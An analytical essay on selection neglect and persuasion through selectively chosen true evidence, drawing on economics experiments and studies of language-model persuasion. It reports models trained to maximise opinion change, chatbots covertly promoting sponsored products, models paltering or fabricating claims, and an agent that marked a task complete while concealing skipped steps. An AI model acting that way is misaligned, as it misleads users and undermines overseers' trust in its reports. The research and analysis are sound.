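The judge and the certificate buyer both think about why they are seeing this evidence and not some other. Many people instead treat the evidence in front of them as if nobody with an interest in the outcome had chosen it. Economists call this selection neglect. A sender can do such a person real harm without saying anything false.

### Three successes out of ten

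Suppose half of all products are good, and a good product succeeds in 60 percent of trials while a bad one succeeds in 40 percent. A seller runs ten trials of his product. If at least three succeed, he shows the customer three successes and nothing else. Otherwise, he shows her nothing.

A customer who neglects selection reasons as if the seller had run only the three trials she sees. A good product is 1.5 times as likely as a bad one to succeed in any single trial, so three successes favour a good product by 1.5³, or 3.375 to 1. Since she started at even odds, her probability that the product is good is

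3.375 / (3.375 + 1) = 0.77.

A customer who allows for selection asks how likely the seller was to have three successes to show. With ten trials, a good product produces at least three 98.8 percent of the time, but a bad one does so 83.3 percent of the time. Her probability is

0.988 / (0.988 + 0.833) = 0.54.

Both customers saw the same three real trials. The first customer would have been right if the seller had run only those three.

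More trials widen the gap. If the seller runs 100, even a bad product almost always yields ten successes to show. Seeing those ten raises the first customer's belief to 0.98, while the second's stays at 0.50.

### Why silence can be better than evidence

Suppose the customer gains $20 from a good product and loses $30 from a bad one, so she should buy only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.6. With no evidence, she doesn't buy. If she sees three successes and allows for selection, she puts the probability at 0.54 and still doesn't buy. If she neglects selection, she buys, expecting to gain $8.57, but loses $2.87 on average. The seller can show three successes for 91 of every 100 products, so she loses about $261 over 100 products, whereas she would have lost nothing if he had shown her no evidence.

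A rational receiver with a correct prior can't suffer this, because her posteriors average to her prior. If this customer infers nothing from silence, her posteriors average about 0.75, although only half the products are good. She ends at 0.77 in 91 percent of cases and stays at 0.5 in the rest. The inequality that protected the judge doesn't apply to beliefs that rise on average.

The limit on the sender's success also no longer applies. He could raise a rational customer's belief from 0.5 to 0.77 at most 65 percent of the time, whatever evidence he produced. With a folder of ordinary trials, he can do the same to a customer who does not allow for selection 91 percent of the time.

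Like the judge with the wrong prior, this customer is worse off with the evidence than she would have been without it. Her prior is correct, but she is mistaken about how the evidence was selected.

### Which path carries the error

A designer who wants to keep the evidence path and cut the bias path has to decide whether this customer's conclusion is 0.77 or 0.54.

There is a decent case for 0.77. She weighs the trials she sees correctly, and if she believes the seller ran only three, Bayes' rule gives that number. On this view, her conclusion belongs on the evidence path. But we could also say that anyone dealing with a seller should realise that he picks which trials to show, and that overlooking this is a plain error, which the designer meant to put on the bias path.

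Under the Bayesian standard, the correct conclusion depends on what the person knows about how the assistant chooses its messages. She makes the same purchase and takes the same loss in both cases, but her error belongs to the evidence path if she had no reason to suspect the other seven trials, and to the bias path if she knew about them and didn't use that knowledge.

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 for a purchase. If the designer uses 0.77 as the customer's conclusion, showing three successes earns the full reward, so training will favour it. If she uses 0.54 instead, the objective predicts no purchase and the message earns nothing.

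To get the second result, the designer has to do more than cut an arrow. The customer had the habit of ignoring selection before the conversation began, so holding her biases at their default leaves it in place, like the newspaper coverage in the judge's case. The designer has to work out what the customer would conclude without the habit. This requires knowing the rule the assistant uses to pick its evidence, and training keeps changing that rule.

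### People who know the rule and ignore it

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people neglect selection only because nobody tells them about it. The subjects, at the University of Bonn, knew exactly how a computer selected what they saw.

The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and subjects had to estimate the average of the six. Each subject first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her every remaining number that agreed with her guess, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore infer that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. Subjects had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

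In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 to anyone who had guessed "above". Those four numbers average 130, but counting the two missing ones as 70 each gives the correct estimate of 110. The 74 subjects who faced this selection gave a mean estimate of 119. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers plus a "70" in place of each missing one, and their mean estimate was 110, so they could evidently do the arithmetic.

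Enke put all eight tasks on a common scale, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The selected group scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Among subjects whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87 percent either got it exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely, so the group result doesn't mean that everyone made half the correction.

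Several further versions of the task looked for the reason:

- A note on the screen reminding subjects of the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half.
- Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the neglect, although each missing number was as easy to infer as before.
- When the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, many subjects still averaged only what they could see.
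- Subjects who had already done six tasks, and learned the true answer after each round, showed no less neglect than those who hadn't.

Enke concludes that many people fail to correct for selection because the missing numbers never come to mind, not because they try to and get the mathematics wrong.

These subjects knew the rule, so by the Bayesian standard their error belongs on the bias path. Their neglect also seems less like a fixed habit, because the task's difficulty and a single reminder both changed its extent. An assistant could therefore increase the neglect by surrounding its chosen facts with figures that take effort to work through. Cutting the bias path would remove the assistant's reason to do that, but not its reason to exploit whatever neglect remains.

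People can neglect selection even when no one is trying to persuade them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of this in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated.

### Receivers who face a human sender

Enke's computer had nothing to gain from a high estimate, and people might be more careful when they know that the sender wants to persuade them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

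An urn was red or yellow with equal probability and contained balls marked A, B, C and D. In a red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds. In a yellow urn, 10 percent were As and 45 percent were Ds. The sender saw the urn's colour and the letters on some balls drawn from it. He could show the receiver a few of these balls but couldn't invent any. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher the probability she stated, while she did better the more accurate she was.

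The experimenters varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many he had to choose from (the same number, 10, or 50). Both players knew these numbers. Each subject played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new random pairing each round. After every round, everyone saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender could have shown. The results come from the last 15 rounds, when subjects had had time to learn.

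Receivers did understand that evidence is weaker when the sender can choose what to show. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, they put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which matches Bayes' rule. When he had 50 balls and showed an A, they put it at 0.64. But an A is almost no evidence in that case, since 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99 percent of the time. If every sender had shown his best ball, the correct probability would have been 0.50. It was a little higher because some senders held back, for reasons discussed below.

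For one-ball messages of equal quality, receivers lowered their estimates by 17 to 19 percentage points when the sender could choose from 10 or 50 balls. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers should have lowered their estimates by 26 to 29 points. With three-ball messages, they made most of the needed correction when the sender had 10 balls to choose from (25 of 31 points), but less of it when the sender had 50 (28 of 43 points).

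The table shows how far receivers' estimates were above the best possible guess, in percentage points.

| What the receiver saw | One-ball messages | Three-ball messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball the sender had | +5.0 | −3.3 |
| Nothing, though the sender could have shown every ball | +9.9 | +14.6 |
| A full message chosen from 10 balls | +11.6 | +4.7 |
| A full message chosen from 50 balls | +10.1 | +11.3 |

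Receivers were sceptical enough in two of these cases, three balls out of three and three out of ten, where their errors are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other cases they were too optimistic. They were also somewhat optimistic about a single ball that the sender hadn't been able to choose, so neglect of selection can't explain all of their optimism.

Because of these mistakes, receivers missed much of the information they were given. When senders showed three balls out of 50, receivers' guesses had a correlation of 0.15 with the urn's colour, compared with the 0.39 they would have had if receivers had interpreted the balls perfectly.

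Farina and colleagues explain the pattern with a mixture of sophisticated receivers, who reason correctly, and naive ones, who take the balls at face value and draw no conclusion from missing ones. They model the naive receivers as good Bayesians with a wrong belief about the sender's strategy, which would put the error on the evidence path. Enke's explanation, that missing evidence doesn't come to mind, would put it on the bias path. Both fit a receiver who sees an A picked from 50 balls and says 0.64, so a designer couldn't tell from her behaviour which description to use. I expect knowledge of the rule to settle some cases, but Farina's receivers knew how many balls the sender had and still fit the first description.

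### Silence and complicated reports

Unraveling depends on receivers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

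The urn experiment supports the same conclusion. Senders who had one ball showed it 66 percent of the time, although the theory predicts at least 78 percent. When senders showed nothing, receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by about 10 percentage points, even after at least 15 rounds in which they had seen what silent senders were hiding. Receivers in many versions of the game did grow more sceptical with practice, so feedback seems to help them interpret silence, but slowly, and few people ever find out what a real seller withheld.

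Senders sometimes overestimate how suspicious receivers will be. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information. They thought that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers became no more sceptical, because they didn't connect the sender's two choices.

Forcing senders to report everything truthfully may not be enough either. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) required this but let senders choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

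### Human senders who hold back

Most senders in the urn experiment behaved much as the theory predicts. More than half showed their best balls in at least 80 percent of the last 15 rounds. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Every ball was real, so they couldn't have lied, but they gave up money to avoid misleading anyone.

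When senders could show three balls out of ten, 9 percent fell into this group. They earned an average of 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who showed their best balls. When there were 50 balls to choose from, 17 percent fell into this group, and they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65.

The senders' restraint made everyone's evidence more informative. If all senders had shown their best ball out of 50, even a perfect reader's guesses would have had a correlation of only 0.06 with the urn's colour. With the senders' real behaviour, that correlation was 0.38. The senders' conscience therefore partly protected receivers. A reward for raising the receiver's estimate gives an assistant no reason to show the same restraint.

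Deception-averse senders also make compulsory disclosure less useful than it looks. Some of them hid a good ball when the urn was yellow, so receivers could learn something from their silence. In a simulation based on the one-ball game, forcing every sender to show his ball left the correlation between guesses and colour unchanged at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 if receivers also became better at reading the evidence.

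People may also fail to exploit commitment fully. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) studies unsupported claims, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in one experimental framework. The theory predicts that commitment makes senders reveal less when receivers can verify messages and more when they can't, as in the prosecutor example.

Subjects responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some senders showed what Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blindness. They revealed too much when receivers could verify their messages and too little when they couldn't, roughly as they would have without commitment. In theory, a sender with full commitment conveys the same amount of information whether or not his messages are verifiable, but verifiable messages conveyed more in the experiment.

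### Accurate stories about vaccines

Students guessing the colour of an urn are in a very different situation from the public reading the news. The best-known measurement outside the laboratory comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which compared false stories about Covid vaccines with stories that fact-checkers had not flagged but that still made the vaccines look dangerous.

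They ran survey experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed readers' intention to get vaccinated. They used these results, ratings from a crowd of readers and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, then multiplied each predicted effect by the number of people who had seen the link.

False stories did more damage per view than unflagged sceptical ones, but few people saw them. Flagged misinformation is estimated to have lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, and unflagged sceptical stories by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One of the most widely seen unflagged stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection. Around 50 million people saw it on Facebook, several times the number of views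 that all flagged misinformation received.

The doctor had died, and the authorities were investigating. But a reader can't judge the risk from one death without knowing how many people had the injection and how many would have died anyway. Somewhat under 1 percent of Americans die in an ordinary year, so more than 300 of every million die every two weeks. Healthy doctors die much less often, but with tens of millions of injections, some deaths like this were bound to follow by chance. Newspapers report those deaths and not the people who stay well after the injection, the same kind of selection Enke built into his experiment.

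The 2.28 points are an estimate of stated intentions, not missed vaccinations, made by adding up the effects of single headlines over many views. A story that no fact-checker flagged may still be inaccurate in some details. The newspaper had no evident wish to put people off vaccines, so it was not acting as a seller would. The study also can't show how much of the effect came from readers overestimating the risk and how much came from the fear that such a death arouses. A designer would need to make that distinction to separate the evidence path from the bias path.

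## Selective and truthful persuasion by language models

Several large experiments have measured how much language models can change people's opinions. To learn about the evidence path from these experiments, we also need to know whether the models' claims were true, what the models left out, and whether people ended up worse informed than if they had seen all the evidence. Researchers have often checked whether the claims were true, but have rarely checked the other two.

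### A test built on Bayesian persuasion

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's model into a test in which one language model argues with another. The claims come from four collections of human arguments, including debates from a debating website and a Reddit forum. The receiving model rates its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sending model argues for the claim, either in one message or over three rounds, and its score is how many points the receiver's position rises.

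The main test used 475 claims, and the receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

These senders date from early 2025 or before. With a single message, the receiver mattered more than the sender. DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48.

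Cheng and You then trained an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, using the change in the receiver's position as the reward. Over three rounds, its average gain against the Llama receiver it trained with rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement carried over to Mistral, a receiver not used in training, where the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67. With only a single message, its gain against Llama hardly changed.

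The receiver is easier to exploit in the test than in the theory, because the sender can write anything and the receiver never learns what rule the sender follows.

Some of the gains are also larger than we would expect from a Bayesian receiver. Suppose the receiver's position rises from 1 to 7 in even steps as its belief in the claim rises. Its belief can't rise on average, so the sender can gain only by sometimes raising it just enough to reach the next step. The concave closure of this step function is always less than one point above the function, so the average gain should be below one point. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points with Llama over three rounds and 1.48 with Mistral after one message. Perhaps the steps are uneven, or the receivers began with too low an opinion of these claims, but a simpler explanation is that they took the arguments at face value. Cheng and You asked 45 people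 to read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, and the readers generally found Llama's changes of position reasonable, though that is a looser standard than Bayes' rule.

In an automatic classification of the messages, senders relied most on evidence, credibility and the impact of the claim. Cheng and You's main text doesn't report checking whether the evidence was true, so the gains could come from true facts, invented ones or both. It also doesn't compare the receiver's final position with the one the receiver would have reached with full information. Cheng and You found that larger models varied their messages more from round to round and interpret this as adaptive disclosure, but a sender can vary its messages without withholding anything.

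The game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes selection easier to observe. The persuader argues for one of several proposals with fixed attributes, so the experimenters can record which facts it disclosed and count how often it disclosed all of them and still failed to persuade.

### Persuasion by volume of claims

The number of factual claims a model makes predicts well how far it will shift people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts and evidence, then compared people's opinions with those of a control group.

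The instruction to give information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The experimenters also checked 466,769 of the claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. That is more than nine inaccurate claims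 per conversation, compared with about two.

In an experiment that resembles training for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. For open models with only basic conversational training, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model's training did not reward lying itself, but it also did not favor true claims over false ones.

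The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When the experimenters told one model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because such a small change in accuracy might not have a visible effect. Across all conditions, though, the experimenters found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

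Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to replies about as long and as slow as a debater's did. That limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

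Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to the person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Much of the effect would run through the evidence path under the first explanation, and through the bias path under the last. Even if every claim were true, a receiver who allowed for selection would learn little from the number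 of claims, because a model that can produce 37 claims for one side can often produce nearly as many for the other.

The AI was also better at soliciting donations. A further experiment compared a model instructed to explain what donations achieve with professional fundraisers who had worked for the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to a control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants rated the model higher on every mechanism the experimenters asked about, including emotional ones, so we can't credit the result to facts alone.

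Most of the change in opinions faded. Among people the experimenters contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Both studies involve true and false claims selected to support one side. Neither can show that people were worse off than they would have been with full information, partly because policy questions have no agreed answer to compare people's conclusions with.

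### Persuasion restricted to accurate statements

Conspiracy theories are easier to judge, because most of them are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In a study of 814 people, it was allowed to lie. In another, of 818 people, it was instructed to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automatic fact-checker with web access rated its claims.

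| Instructions | Change in belief, points | Clearly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the theory, lying allowed | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Argue for the theory, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Argue against the theory, lying allowed | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Argue against the theory, accurate arguments only | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The accuracy rule reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60 percent, with no significant loss in its ability to argue against them. A likely reason is that most of the debunking effect comes from the factual content of the model's replies, according to an account of research on such conversations by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

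Part of the reduction occurred because the model didn't always follow its instructions. In 14.8 percent of the conversations in which it had to argue for the theory accurately, it didn't make the case at all, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, so the remaining ones must have raised it by about 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues calculate that accurate persuasion kept 64 percent of its usual effect when the model did make the case. This figure may be too high, since the model may have complied more often on theories with more true facts in their favour.

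The two accurate conditions give the clearest measurement so far of how much a sender can persuade people by choosing among true statements. Participants in both conditions started out equally unsure and talked to the same model under the same accuracy rule, but they ended up about 15.5 points apart, depending on which side the model was told to take. Clearly false claims made up only 4 to 6 percent of the total in both conditions, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Tone and framing could explain some of it, because the rule covered only whether the model's claims were true.

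Costello and colleagues describe the method as paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem to support a false conclusion. When the model was allowed to lie, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average for all such conversations.

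The fact-checker rated 91 percent of the theories false, so people who came to believe them more were almost certainly worse informed than they would have been with all the evidence. Corrections after the experiment give a rough idea of the harm. In the study where the model could lie, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below where it had started. Such a correction would be harder to write for a conversation containing only true statements.

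In a later study of 1,272 people, four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False claims made up 41 percent of Claude's claims, 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's, so Claude was at least as persuasive as the other two with a smaller share of false claims. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. This shows that a developer can produce a model that avoids misleading conclusions as well as false claims.

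A path-specific objective that treated every true statement as legitimate evidence would be about as strict as the accuracy rule. It would allow all of the 15.5-point gap except any part that came from tone, framing and the few remaining falsehoods.

### Assistants with something to sell

An assistant that recommends products can have a commercial reason to be selective. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. The researchers randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored".

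| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

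The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero. The small drop after the warning wasn't statistically significant. Like Enke's subjects, many of these shoppers knew that someone had selected what they saw but made little use of that knowledge.

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques in the chatbots' descriptions. With open instructions to promote, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Claims about a book's reputation that could not be checked against the catalogue were 43 points more common, but demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common. The chatbots also discouraged people from choosing the other books, often by attaching warnings to them or describing them in a flat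 sentence that gave no reason to read them.

Those last two techniques had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, stronger than any kind of praise. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their techniques in response to each shopper. If it is causal, cutting the bias path would remove the incentive to use superlatives, but not the incentive to leave out a rival book's strengths. A chatbot could do that without using superlatives.

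The chatbot with neutral descriptions is the closest this experiment has to an even-handed adviser. Compared with it, the promoting chatbot moved about 34 in every 100 shoppers to a sponsored book. It is less clear that this harmed them. When shoppers were offered a dollar in place of their book, between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. But they were valuing books they hadn't read, based partly on what the same chatbot had told them. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their choice fell by about 5 percentage points in the three promotion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

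Sponsored recommendations may be easier to resist when the user sets the form of the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on chatbot advertising, using twelve models, and found that adding about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) to the user's request removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. A table that compares products on the same points makes it harder to give a rival product an unenthusiastic description. The remedy didn't cover cases where the sponsored product was harmful.

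### Omission without instructions to persuade

In the human experiments, the models were explicitly told which way to push. Training can also reward misleading answers without anyone asking for them. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who rate them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) builds on such work. It studies paltering, which an accuracy check on individual statements would miss, alongside empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. It argues that a model becomes indifferent to truth when it can earn reward without being truthful.

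Newer tests put agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in situations where honesty has a downside. *DecepEval* (2026) has 1,532 test cases from 28 professional scenarios. Each comes in a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions made nine frontier models deceive more often, including models that rarely did so in the neutral versions. The benchmark counts all kinds of deception, so selective reporting itself may not have increased.

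*AgentDecept* (2026) includes a case closer to selective reporting. An agent had to add some items and remove others, but it made only the additions. It then marked the job complete in the user's task manager and reported the additions without mentioning that it had skipped the removals. This combines an omission with a false claim that the job was complete. The user was clearly worse off than with a full report, because she didn't know there was still work to do.

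Such behaviour varies a lot between current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception in the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had few cases, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs on which the judge reached a clear verdict. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was itself one of the language models tested. Unlike a user who sees only the agent's report, it could compare the report with the full record of what the agent had done.

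## Whether steering by true evidence counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind by giving her reasons. A designer who cuts the bias path and keeps the evidence path relies on this contrast. If the contrast holds, the remaining influence is legitimate, however one-sided the evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026) raises the worry that choosing which accurate facts to present might itself manipulate people. Even nutrition labels may subtly lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste.

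Three cases help to test the main accounts of manipulation. In each, the sender says nothing false and influences the receiver only through evidence:

- A prosecutor designs an investigation to win as many convictions as he can, and the judge knows exactly how it works.
- A seller runs ten trials of a product and shows a customer three successes. She has no reason to think there were any other trials.
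- A doctor recommends a vaccine without mentioning a true news report about a healthy man who died two weeks after his injection. The doctor has good grounds to think the death was a coincidence, and he expects the patient to take it as proof of danger. She accepts the vaccine, which is the right choice for her.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These include her abilities to revise her beliefs logically, judge her options by her own values and act on her conclusions. Brainwashing, for example, bypasses these capacities, while officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law subvert them, because frightened people give too much weight to safety.

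On this view the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge, because the judge revises her beliefs as Bayes' rule requires and convicts only when her own standard allows it. The doctor doesn't manipulate his patient either, because she reasons well about what he tells her and would have reasoned badly about the fact he leaves out.

The seller is harder to classify, because he does nothing to cloud the customer's thinking. But Gorin also considers a broader sense of subversion, in which influence subverts a person's reasoning if it stops that reasoning from serving her own ends. In his example, a physician thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old woman who insists on having it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90 percent do, and she turns it down. He didn't create her bias, but he used it to lead her away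 from what she wanted. In this broader sense, the seller also subverts the customer's reasoning, because his selection stops it from helping her avoid bad products, as she wants to. This is true whether we put her mistake on the evidence path or the bias path.

Gorin rejects the dominant view even in its broader forms. In one counterexample, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life is worth living only if God exists. James finds the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully and kills himself. James doesn't interfere with Jacques's reasoning or exploit a bias, and Jacques acts consistently with everything he believes and values.

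James arguably exploits a bad reason, since the absence of God doesn't justify suicide, so Gorin adds two cases in which the reasons are good. In the first, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read about the plan in his journal, she could fairly say he had been manipulating her all along. In the second, a candidate who cares only about global warming argues for popular policies, which we can suppose are also the right ones, so that she can win office and cut emissions against her voters' wishes.

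These examples make it hard to maintain that good reasons can never be used to manipulate someone. They are less relevant to the prosecutor, because in both examples the speaker hides why they are giving the reasons, while the judge knows what the prosecutor wants. Someone could accept everything Gorin says about the friend and the voters and still deny that the prosecutor manipulates the judge.

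### Failing to track reasons

Gorin's own account does apply to people who are open about their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2018 definition of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The definition builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that a good reason can also be the most effective way to influence someone, and that a person who cares only about the effect will use whichever reason works.

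One way to apply this account is to ask how the sender's evidence would change if the facts were different. The doctor would advise against the vaccine if it were dangerous, so his advice tracks the reasons even though he selects which ones to give. The seller can show three successes for 99 percent of good products and 83 percent of bad ones, so what he shows hardly depends on the product's quality. The prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 43 percent of innocent ones. He designed it to produce those false positives, and it tracks guilt only as closely as he needs it to. By this test he is probably a manipulator, although the judge knows everything about his method.

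One difficulty, which the encyclopedia entry also raises, is that a person might respond to several kinds of reasons. After a "guilty" result, the judge's evidence supports conviction and acquittal equally, so she responds correctly to the reasons she has. But half of the defendants she convicts are innocent. Whether the prosecutor has made her respond badly to reasons therefore depends on whether we mean the reasons her evidence gives her or the reasons the facts give her.

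This account raises a problem for a path-specific objective that keeps the evidence path, because the objective scores evidence by what the user does after seeing it. If the reward is 1 for a purchase, a fact that leads her to make a bad purchase scores higher than one that leads her to avoid it. The training therefore treats evidence as a means of causing the rewarded action, even when every item of evidence is a good reason for something.

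It is less clear that a trained system deliberately fails to track reasons. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation avoids this question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator influences someone without regard to whether his method reveals reasons to her. This indifference is easier to attribute to an AI system than a plan to mislead. The entry also raises the possibility of calling a system manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

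### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person being influenced isn't consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware.

Under this definition, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, because the judge knows his method, but the seller does manipulate. So does the doctor, because his patient has no idea that he left anything out. Under the other accounts, the doctor does not manipulate, because those accounts depend on the quality of the patient's reasoning or of the doctor's motives, and both are good.

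Manipulation can't be only a matter of hidden influence, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually obvious to the people who suffer them. When the influence works through evidence, telling people about the selection can also make it open while leaving most of it in place. Many of Enke's subjects knew how the evidence was selected but didn't account for it, and warning Salvi and colleagues' shoppers about the chatbot's bias made little difference to what they chose.

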